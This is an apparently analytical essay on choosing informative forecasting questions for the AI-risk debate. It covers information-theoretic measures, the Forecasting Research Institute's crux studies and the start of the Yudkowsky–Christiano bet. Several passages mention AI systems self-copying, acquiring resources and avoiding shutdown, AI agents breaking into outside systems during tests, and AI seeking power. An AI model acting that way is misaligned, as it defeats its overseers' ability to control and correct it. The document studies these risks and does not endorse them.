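### Lindley, Box and Hill

In 1956, Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* applied Claude Shannon's information theory to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Lindley valued an experiment in advance by the average amount it would reduce a person's uncertainty. He measured that uncertainty using *entropy*, which for a choice between two views is one bit when they seem equally probable and zero when the person is certain of one.

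A bystander who thinks A and B equally likely will be 80% sure of one of them after an 80/20 test, whatever the result. Her entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so she gains 0.28 bits. A bystander who was already 99% sure of B would gain only about 0.01 bits on average from the same test, because she has little uncertainty left to lose. According to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's measure is equivalent to what information theorists call *mutual information*, and José Bernardo gave it a justification in decision theory only in 1979.

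Unlike Lindley's measure, expected bits don't depend on a person's prior, so they are more practical in a dispute between two committed people.

In 1967, George Box and William Hill applied the entropy idea to choosing between rival scientific models. Two years earlier, Hunter and Reiner had suggested a simpler method, running the experiment at the point where the models' predictions differ most. According to *GPdoemd* (2018), a paper on software for designing such experiments, Box and Hill objected that this ignores experimental noise and uncertainty about each model's parameters. A big difference in predictions does little to separate the models if the measurements scatter even more widely. The same is true of yes/no questions, as the ten-point gaps in the table show.

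Box and Hill chose the experiment with the largest expected change in entropy over the models. They worked with an upper bound on that change, according to *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches* (2018). For two views, where w is the prior probability of A, the bound is:

w × (1 − w) × (expected bits for A + expected bits for B)

If one side gives an outcome an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, the calculation at even odds is 0.25 × 2.4, or 0.6 bits. This is about twice the true figure of 0.28 bits, but the calculation shows how the two directions of the divergence combine in a single score.

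Later statisticians found a weakness in Box and Hill's method that also applies to AI disputes. The method ranks the models only against each other, so it selects the least inaccurate one, however inaccurate it is. *GPdoemd* describes alternatives in which the experimenter checks each model against the data and may discard them all. Two forecasters can do the same by naming, before the test, a range of results that would count against both forecasts.

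*Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) notes that the best design for estimating a quantity usually differs from the best design for telling models apart, so a good measurement may not be a good test.

### Telling theories apart and bringing people together

Expected bits measure how well a test distinguishes two theories. Many people who propose tests want the disputants to end up closer together instead. A test that distinguishes the theories very well can still be bad at bringing the disputants together.

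In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked two groups for the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The initial median was 25% in the group concerned about AI and 0.1% in the sceptical group. Suppose one person from each group sees evidence that both consider ten times as likely in a world where a catastrophe is coming as in one where it is not.

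In odds, 25% is 1 to 3 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. The evidence multiplies both by ten, to 10 to 3 and 10 to 999. On a logarithmic scale it adds the same amount to each, about 3.3 bits:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 points |
| After ten-to-one evidence for catastrophe | 77% | 1% | 76 points |
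| After ten-to-one evidence against it | 3.2% | 0.01% | 3.2 points |

In each case, the two people interpreted the evidence the same way and so multiplied their odds by the same factor. The gap between them in percentage points tripled in one case and nearly vanished in the other, but the gap in log-odds stayed at 8.4 bits, because her odds were 333 times his both before and after the evidence.

The right measure of disagreement depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe cares about the probability itself, so a difference between 77% and 1% matters more to her than one between 25% and 0.1%. To find out whether the evidence is accumulating on one side, she should look at the log-odds instead and ignore the widening gap in percentage points.

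### What each side can expect of the other

Write U for the ultimate question, here whether AI causes a catastrophe, and C for a possible crux that resolves sooner. ¬C means that C does not happen. A person whose forecasts are consistent must satisfy:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(¬C) × P(U | ¬C)

The left-hand side is her current forecast. The right-hand side is the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The two sides are equal, so she cannot expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she did expect that, she should already have changed her current forecast.

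This also limits how far a confident person can expect to move. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Adeeb, who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that he will ever learn something that raises his forecast to 0.1%. Similarly, a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% contradicts himself if he says that an event is 20% likely and would raise his forecast to 1%, because his current forecast would then have to be at least 20% of 1%, or 0.2%.

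A forecaster can expect a test to move somebody else's forecast in a particular direction, but not his own. Suppose the concerned forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% and the sceptic puts it at 0.1%. The test will come out yes with a probability of 10/11 if a catastrophe is coming and 1/11 if it is not, so either answer provides ten-to-one evidence. She puts the probability of a yes at about 30%, and he puts it at about 9%. Her forecast would rise to 77% after a yes and fall to 3.2% after a no. Weighted by her probabilities for the two results, those forecasts average 25%, which is where she started. Weighted by his, they average 10%, so he expects the test to bring her down from 25% to 10%. She expects it to bring him up, but only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

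In their summary of the *Roots of Disagreement* project, the Forecasting Research Institute's researchers said they were exploring a measure of this kind under the name *counterpart credences*, a credence being a degree of belief. It would show how far one group will update on average if the other group is right about how likely a crux is. They described it in words only. A natural formula for forecaster a, paired with forecaster b, is:

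counterpart credence of a = Pb(C) × Pa(U | C) + Pb(¬C) × Pa(U | ¬C)

The conditional forecasts are a's own, but b supplies the probability of the crux. In the example, the concerned forecaster's counterpart credence is 10% and the sceptic's is 0.3%. Subtracting a's present forecast leaves a product:

expected shift of a = [Pb(C) − Pa(C)] × [Pa(U | C) − Pa(U | ¬C)]

For a to move towards b on average, they must disagree about the crux, and the crux must matter to a. Many of the usual AI forecasting questions fail the first condition. The sceptic in this example barely moves because the crux matters little to him, and even a yes takes his probability only to 1%.

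### Value of information and value of discrimination

The institute's two main measures for rating questions also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they apply it to people's forecasts of U. For any two probabilities x and y, write:

KL(x, y) = x × log(x/y) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The *value of information* (VOI) of a crux, for one person, is the average divergence between the forecast she will hold once she knows the answer and the forecast she holds now:

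VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(¬C) × KL(P(U | ¬C), P(U))

This is Lindley's measure with U in place of the choice between two theories. McCaslin and colleagues describe it as the person's expected gain in logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. An event that would change her mind completely has a low VOI if she thinks it is almost impossible.

A person who is nearly certain has little to learn, so her VOI is low for every question. To compare people, the institute divides by the most that anyone with her forecast could gain, which is the entropy of U:

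percentage-of-maximum VOI = VOI / H(U), where H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − P(¬U) × log P(¬U)

A score of 100% would mean that the crux is as good as an oracle who reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues use two example forecasters, one from each camp, to show what a good near-term crux looks like. The first four rows below are theirs, and the remaining rows are calculated from the formulas and given in bits.

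| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 25% | 1% |
| P(C) | 20% | 20% |
| P(U given C) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(U given ¬C) | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0.042 | 0.0077 |
| Maximum possible VOI | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| Percentage of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster's value of information (VOI) is more than five times the sceptic's, but the sceptic resolves a larger share of his uncertainty because he had so little to begin with.

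Anyone comparing these figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's should check the base of the logarithm. In one of Rosenberg and colleagues' examples, a forecaster called Alice has a VOI of 0.0045, or 2.08% of her maximum. The formulas above give both numbers if the logarithms are to base 10. In bits, her VOI is 0.015. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post whose code follows the institute's software package, also uses base-10 logarithms but labels the result as bits. Multiplying a base-10 value by 3.32 converts it to bits, and the percentage is the same in any base. The institute's package contains several versions of each measure, so a published score should include its formula.

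A footnote in *Conditional Trees* also makes the small mistake of equating the divergence after a yes with the fall in entropy after a yes. The two are equal only when averaged over both answers. If the answer is no, the concerned forecaster goes from 25% to 29.7% and becomes less certain, so her entropy rises. The divergence is still positive, because she has learnt something.

The *value of discrimination* (VOD) concerns two people. It compares their present disagreement with the disagreement they can expect once the crux resolves. McCaslin and colleagues measure disagreement by what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast, if the other were right. Adding the two gains gives:

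D(x, y) = KL(x, y) + KL(y, x)

This simplifies to the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so it reflects both ways of looking at the catastrophe forecasts. Then:

VOD = D now − [P*(C) × D if yes + P*(¬C) × D if no]

The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so the institute bases P*(C) on the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. The institute calls a question a *convergent crux* if its VOD is positive, meaning that the two should expect to disagree less after the answer, and a *divergent crux* if its VOD is negative. The percentage-of-maximum VOD is VOD divided by D now, and averaging the two gains instead of adding them would not change it.

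Suppose that Rosenberg and colleagues' two illustrative forecasters have the same crux in mind, though Rosenberg and colleagues do not claim this. Their disagreement, D, is currently 1.21 bits. If the crux happens, their forecasts will be 6.2% and 3.37%, and D will fall to 0.03. If it does not, their forecasts will be 29.7% and 0.41%, and D will rise to 1.96. Both give the crux a 20% chance, so the expected disagreement is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 1.96, or 1.57 bits. The VOD is therefore −0.36 bits, about −30% of their present disagreement. Although the question is among the better ones for each forecaster separately, it will probably increase their disagreement.

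A second problem with using it as a test is that the two sides have not agreed on what a yes would mean. A yes would lower the concerned forecaster's odds on catastrophe by a factor of about five but raise the sceptic's by a factor of about three and a half.

### Would a good question already have closed the gap?

The best question in the *Roots of Disagreement* project was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, less than the institute's researchers had hoped. They suggested that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would reduce their disagreement much, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less."

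This is correct about each person's own forecast. A forecaster cannot expect the answer to move her towards her opponent, or she would have moved already. It is also correct about the pair if they agree on how likely the crux is. Both average forecasts then stay the same under the same probabilities, and so does the difference between them. The illustrative forecasters' expected gap, for example, is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24 points, the same as their starting gap. VOD is stricter still because the divergence is convex. One very large disagreement therefore outweighs several small ones, and a crux to which both people give the same probability can never have a positive VOD.

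But the remark isn't true in general, and the institute's own report contains a counterexample. Alice (with new numbers) gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it did not. They differ only in how likely they think such growth is, with Alice at 1% and Bob at 44%. The VOD is 99.3% of its maximum. If Bob is right about growth, Alice's counterpart credence is about 40%, and if Alice is right, Bob's is under 2%. Each expects the other to be the one who moves, and neither is inconsistent or has any reason to have moved already.

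The ten-to-one test from earlier is a less extreme case. If we use the compromise probability of a yes, about 17%, its VOD is 37% of the maximum. The concerned forecaster expects the gap to shrink only from 24.9 to 24.7 points, while the sceptic expects it to shrink to 9.9. A single VOD for the pair doesn't show that difference, which is a good reason to calculate counterpart credences as well.

So if strong convergent cruxes are rare, the reason must be what people believe about the next few years, not the logic of forecasting. A question that resolves by 2030 can close a gap about 2100 only if the two sides disagree sharply about 2030. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* turned out not to disagree sharply about 2030. The remark may also be partly true of human behaviour, since people who discover that their whole dispute depends on economic growth will probably start arguing about growth,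 and some of them will change their minds before 2030.

### Ranking the candidates

With a list of possible tests in hand, the two sides can rank them as follows.

1. Remove any question whose answer partly contains the answer to U. *The promise of conditional forecasting* insists on this, because "a catastrophe happens and so does something else" would score very well and teach nobody anything early.

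2. For each remaining question, write down the probability of a yes if A is right and if B is right. Calculate the expected bits in both directions and keep the smaller figure, because nobody knows which view is right.

3. Multiply by the chance that the test produces a usable answer. This is accurate as long as a breakdown is equally likely under both views. An 80/20 experiment with a 40% chance of ending in confusion is still worth 0.72 bits, thirty times as much as a perfectly clean benchmark question at 95% and 90%.

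4. Ask each person separately for P(U), P(C) and P(U | C). McCaslin and colleagues regretted not asking their interviewees for P(C), without which no one can calculate a VOI. The remaining number follows from the others: P(U | ¬C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / P(¬C). If it falls below zero or above one, the forecasts contradict each other and the person should revise them.

5. Make sure that the conditional forecasts take everything into account, including what the event would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulation. A new law might reduce the danger, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force governments to act. A forecaster who considers only the first effect will report the wrong number.

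6. Ask for P(U) again at the end. Thinking about a crux can change a forecast by itself, and *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes someone who goes from 10% to 13% in this way. Its writer counts such inconsistencies as a sign that the crux is informative. For ranking tests, that is a mistake. Somebody who says 10% at first and then 13% whether or not the crux happens has found it irrelevant, yet the formula gives it 1.4% of the maximum VOI.

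7. Compare the factor by which each answer would multiply each person's odds on U. If the factors are close, the two people accept roughly the same likelihood ratio. If they point in opposite directions, the meaning of the result needs more discussion before the question can serve as a test.

8. Sort the survivors by purpose. If the aim is to find out which view is right, use the figure from step 3. If the aim is to bring two particular people together, use VOD, and look at both counterpart credences to see who would do the moving. In either case, set the score against the cost of the test and the wait for its result.

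9. Repeat the calculation with each probability changed by as much as its owner finds plausible. If a candidate goes from first place to fifth because somebody says 1% instead of 0.1%, its place at the top meant very little, and a duller question with a stable score is the safer choice.

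## Finding questions on which the two sides differ

Ranking candidate questions is useful only if the list includes good ones. Forecasting websites have plenty of questions about AI, but their users often pick questions about important events, which may not show which of two views is right. The disputants are a better source, because each of them knows, at least roughly, what their own forecast depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute has consulted disputants in two studies. In one, it interviewed them individually. In the other, in 2023, it had eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI work together for eight weeks.

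### Asking what would change someone's mind

A simple way to begin is to ask the proponent to imagine that by 2030 she agrees with the opponent, and to say what changed her mind. She may name a dramatic event that she hardly expects. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events *red flags*. They would greatly change a forecast, but they are so unlikely that waiting for one will probably teach nobody anything. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked interviewees for events the interviewees considered at least 10% likely.

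Each side then summarizes the other's view, and the other side says whether the summary is right. A test needs the probability of each result under each view, and an opponent who misunderstands the proponent's view will get its probabilities wrong. Even people who know a group well can guess badly. McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who had spent a lot of time with AI-risk experts to pick the questions those experts would find most informative. The guesses were nearly useless when compared with the experts' own answers. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list as a check, ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030. Only four or five experts rated each of these questions, but it is still safest to ask the opponent directly.

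*Double crux*, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops, combines these steps for two people. Each looks for statements on which their view of the main dispute depends, until they find one on which both views depend. For example, the proponent who expects AI to do nearly all AI research by 2032 might say that she would drop her forecast if AI systems could not choose worthwhile research problems without help. The opponent, who expects people to go on directing the research, might say that he would drop his if AI systems could do this. They can then stop arguing about computing power. But they may not yet have a test, since both might expect the same evidence about choosing problems for several years.

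The last step is to turn the interview answer into a question that somebody can resolve. "Major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is research into how AI models work inside) is reasonable in an interview, but people could disagree about what counts as major. McCaslin and colleagues gave this step to a separate team, because AI experts are not especially good at it and interview time is short. The team drafted several versions of each question and asked how much of the original idea each one kept. They imagined cases in which the rules would give a yes although the feared event had not happened, or a no although it had. They also considered whether anybody could check the answer in practice, and how much work the wording would create for a forecaster. If a threshold made the event almost certain or almost impossible, they moved it.

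One interview led to a question about AI taking control of people's lives through administration. The answer to the final version is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or pass one of several similar thresholds for movement, internet access, housing and jobs. The question is clumsy, but two people who disagree about AI can both tell whether AI systems have passed one of these thresholds.

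### The conditional trees study

A *conditional tree* is a diagram that starts from a person's current forecast, branches wherever an event may or may not happen, and ends each branch with a revised forecast. McCaslin and colleagues worked on the method from May 2022 to October 2023. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they defined extinction as the population falling below 5,000 people.

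The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, each for about an hour. After ten minutes of explanation, the interviewee gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then usually asked for signs of rising danger at three successive dates. These were originally 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected AI to advance quickly found them too late, so interviewees soon chose their own. For each date, the interviewee thought of several possible events, chose one, described it in more detail and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

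The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom gave extinction a low probability, spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick answers and the guesses about what the experts would say to cut the list to eleven, and later restored two. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated random selections of the questions, so each question they saw received four to six expert ratings.

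For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus, two forecasting websites. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in forty if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions resolving later, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

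The table gives the five questions that scored highest among superforecasters, the one that scored highest among the experts, and the highest-scoring website question. The scores are average percentages of the maximum VOI.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people without anyone intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
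| AI systems cut many people off from their money, elections, free movement or other necessities | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that germs able to cause extinction are possible and will soon be practical at low cost | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
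| No AI system is both highly capable and, by the available signs, aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Research succeeds in aligning AI that is smarter than people (best website question) | 2030 | 0.28% | not asked |

The order of the questions in this table means little. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant in either group, and one person can account for most of a score. The second question ranks so high because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. His answer scores 25% of his maximum VOI, while the other seven average about 0.5%. Without it, the average for all the interview questions about 2030 falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which makes them roughly six times as informative as the popular ones instead of nine. McCaslin and colleagues kept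 the answer because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger group. That's reasonable, but the figure of nine depends a good deal on one person's view of an unlikely event.

The comparison also favours the interviews because most of their questions had passed a screen for informativeness, whereas the researchers chose the website questions for their popularity. The same eight people whose quick forecasts helped to choose the interview questions later rated them. So the result is evidence for interviewing and screening together. A fairer trial of the interviews would have screened a few hundred website questions first.

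A high score isn't enough to make a question a good test, because the two sides may interpret it differently, as they seem to have done with the question about aligned AI. If no capable AI was aligned by 2070, experts would on average multiply their probability of extinction by 1.5, while superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system as a sign that there would be no highly capable AI. A question that specified "highly capable systems exist, and none of them is aligned" might have led both groups to interpret it the same way.

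The team held 24 interviews and wrote 75 questions, but only 13 were fully rated. To reduce the work, McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions from each, and suggest that language models or paid volunteers could do some of the writing and screening. For a dispute between two people, an afternoon of interviews and half a dozen questions should be enough to tell whether the method is worth pursuing.

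The sample was also small and unusual. The researchers found their experts through recommendations from funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. Since all the raters were either worried experts or sceptical superforecasters, nobody can tell whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their views on AI, their training or their skill at forecasting.

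### Eight weeks of argument

The institute's other project grew out of a tournament in 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion there hardly changed the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics thought that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or that the tournament had lacked people who could argue the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with fewer people and much more contact. They published a long report in 2024. Tetlock (2025) lists the later journal version, in *Risk Analysis*, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

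The format was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each person's view. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended them.

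The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them questioned outside experts on AI risk in three hour-long sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

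The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about eleven of the best into questions, on which each participant spent around ten minutes. This produced 33 questions in all. Each participant later spent about an hour on four of the most promising.

At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

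The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, but little of that was because of the debate. Three of the six who became less worried attributed this to politicians and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which coincided with the project. One had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI taking control without a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Reasons like these help in finding cruxes. When someone changes a forecast because governments reacted faster than expected, they name a kind of event that matters to them and show that it can change their forecast.

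Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end of the study, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' summaries mostly matched. For example, both groups reported that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem.

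The list compiled from the concerned group's answers omits one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too early to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. A few of those answers do mention doubts about rapid economic growth. The survey did not ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, but some volunteered that their opponents had not. Anybody who repeats the exercise should have each participant approve the summary of their own view.

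### The crux that both sides shared

The best question for bringing the two groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without human help.

For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected gap in their forecasts would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by 5.35%. That could happen only if the two disagreed at least a little about what the evaluators would find.

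The question interested the sceptics because a yes would require a demonstration. Theoretical arguments that AI systems would seek power did not persuade most of them, but they would take those arguments more seriously if evaluators saw the behaviour in a real system. The concerned group would learn more from a no, because several more years of progress without these abilities would suggest that such abilities emerge less easily than the group had feared.

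The two sides may still not have had the same event in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who already thinks AI dangerous will tend to imagine the question resolving yes in an alarming way, such as a system resisting a powerful government's attempts to turn it off. A sceptic will imagine a system that meets the criteria on a technicality. Their estimates of how much a yes would matter then refer to different events. The criteria were also uneven. A commenter on a copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary remarked that one was much harder than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, since doing the same would take a team of human engineers. A better version would describe two or three levels of ability and ask for a separate forecast on each.

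The question is still unresolved in late 2026. AI agents can work alone for much longer than the models of 2023 could, and some have broken into outside systems during tests, so parts of the question seem much more plausible than they did when the participants made their forecasts. A yes still requires METR or a similar group to find, under the criteria written in 2023, that a system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, so a break-in alone does not count. The figure of 5.35% also dates from 2023, so two people who want to use this crux now should make new forecasts and say whether the incidents so far have already changed their minds.

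### Why the other questions were weaker

Apart from the evaluators' question, questions that would inform one group were often of little interest to the other. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

These lists reflect what each group was unsure about. Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people, and thinks this usually ends badly for the less capable species, mainly needs to know whether anyone will learn to control it. News that a new technology could kill millions adds little, because she already assumed that a superhuman AI would find some way to do it. The sceptic doubts that assumption, so the same news would matter more to him. But a breakthrough in alignment research would hardly affect his forecast, since he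 already expected people to manage the problem and his forecast can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

Near-term economic effects and most advances in AI's abilities made weak cruxes for both groups, because the groups hardly disagreed about whether AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. A milestone that arrives early is mostly evidence about when this will happen. It doesn't settle whether such systems will have dangerous goals or whether killing everyone is feasible, and the groups disagreed about those questions. Alice and Bob, the institute's invented pair, could nearly settle their dispute by watching economic growth only because both thought that very fast growth would probably end in extinction.

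The conditional trees study fits this pattern, with some exceptions. Superforecasters rated the question about AI systems buying goods on their own as almost uninformative (0.02% of the maximum) and the one about machines matching human intelligence by 2040 as only slightly informative (0.14%). But they rated the question about growth in deep learning revenue as fairly informative, and the experts gave the human-level intelligence question 4.19%. Economic and technical questions shouldn't all be rejected without review, but anyone who proposes one should be able to explain why it bears on the danger of AI as well as the speed of its progress.

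### What the thousand-year forecasts showed

At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a much longer period and a wider range of disasters, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people so miserable that average well-being fell below 4 out of 10. With these changes, the two groups' forecasts were much closer together.

| Event | Concerned median | Sceptics' median | Ratio of their odds |
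|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| AI causes at least one of the severe outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The ratios in the last column are calculated from the medians. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the result that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe over a thousand years. Many of the sceptics also said they were concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

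The thousand-year question changed both the period and the list of disasters, so it can't show by itself which change brought the groups together. The middle row uses a broader outcome but keeps the original date, and the groups' odds still differ by a factor of 47. This suggests that the longer period accounts for much of the convergence, although the comparison is incomplete because there was no question about low well-being before 2100. The sceptics also spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years. Spreading 30% perfectly evenly would put about 2% before 2100, which is not far from the 1% they gave to mass death.

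The groups also differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, so they must have thought that centuries could pass between AI outthinking people at nearly everything and AI running the world.

That interval may be the best place to look for new tests. In some fields AI already does particular tasks better than people, and the two sides could forecast how soon organisations in those fields will let it make the decisions as well. If the sceptics' interval is long because they believe people hand over control slowly, they should expect a longer delay than the concerned group does. The questions would need careful wording, though. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people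 followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully served their interests, or if people gradually enhanced themselves until they were artificial intelligences too. Two forecasters who answered those questions differently could give dates centuries apart even if they agreed about what will happen.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Eight weeks of debate barely changed the participants' forecasts, and they said that learning the answers to their best questions would not change their forecasts much either. Poor questions might explain the second result but not the first, because participants were free to use any argument they liked in the debate.

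It is still fair to criticise the questions. Most of the 250 ideas never received a forecast, and most of those that did got ten minutes. Nobody asked how the participants would react if several surprising things happened together. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that good near-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find in this field. The sceptics' forecasts were also too low for them to expect a large change from any question. But the concerned participants' forecasts had plenty of room to fall, and none of the questions about 2030 looked likely to bring them most of the way down. Better questions would probably close more than 5% of the gap, though it would be surprising if they closed half. The participants' conditional forecasts are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository,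 so anyone who thinks they have a better question can compare it with the ones already tested.

Differences in worldview explain more. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics thought had a poor record as forecasts. This would explain why the debate failed, since it consisted largely of such arguments, and why the sceptics preferred demonstrations.

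An explanation based on "worldview" should predict something, because otherwise the word can become a name for whatever disagreement is left over. If the two groups differ in how far they trust theory, they should also disagree about subjects other than AI. The 2022 tournament offers some support, since the experts there gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and biological risks. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a general outlook can't explain all of it. It would also help to identify which premises the two sides dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts disputed premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. Only disagreements about facts and causes are likely to produce a test.

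The evidence for social influence is one odd finding that, for each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants might follow their peers because disagreeing with them is unpleasant. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants considered their peers well informed and assumed they would change their minds only if something important had happened. Both explanations fit the data. Either way, the question is a poor test because it doesn't identify what would change the peers' minds, which is what the two sides need to find.

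The researchers also sought participants with strong, opposing views who could defend them well, and such people are presumably harder to persuade than the average person. In other sciences, about a third of the scholars surveyed for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* said that a joint study with opponents had led to a change in beliefs, so a stalemate is not inevitable. But those scholars had usually run an experiment together, while the participants in 2023 had only arguments and forecasts, with no new results.

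In the first half of 2024, seven of the sceptical superforecasters from the collaboration gave new forecasts of extinction for the conditional trees study. Five had not changed their forecasts since the previous July, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the changes came from recent events or from thinking through sixteen detailed scenarios. If these two forecasters had each written a sentence explaining the change on the day they made it, that would have answered the question and might have supplied a better crux than many of the 250.

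## Agreeing the terms of a bet: the mathematical olympiad case

Most of the questions in the institute's studies will not resolve before 2030, so nobody knows yet how the participants will respond to the answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, have already been through the whole process. Between 2021 and 2025, they found a question they disagreed on, gave probabilities for it and learnt the result. Christiano wrote down in advance what the result would mean to him. The question was a weak test, and they did not settle some of its terms until days before the result.

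### The search

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Christiano expected AI to first become steadily more valuable in many industries and attract so much investment that no single project could leap far ahead. Yudkowsky thought a research prototype might acquire the kind of general ability that separates humans from chimpanzees, and that the world might end soon afterwards, without an economic boom first.

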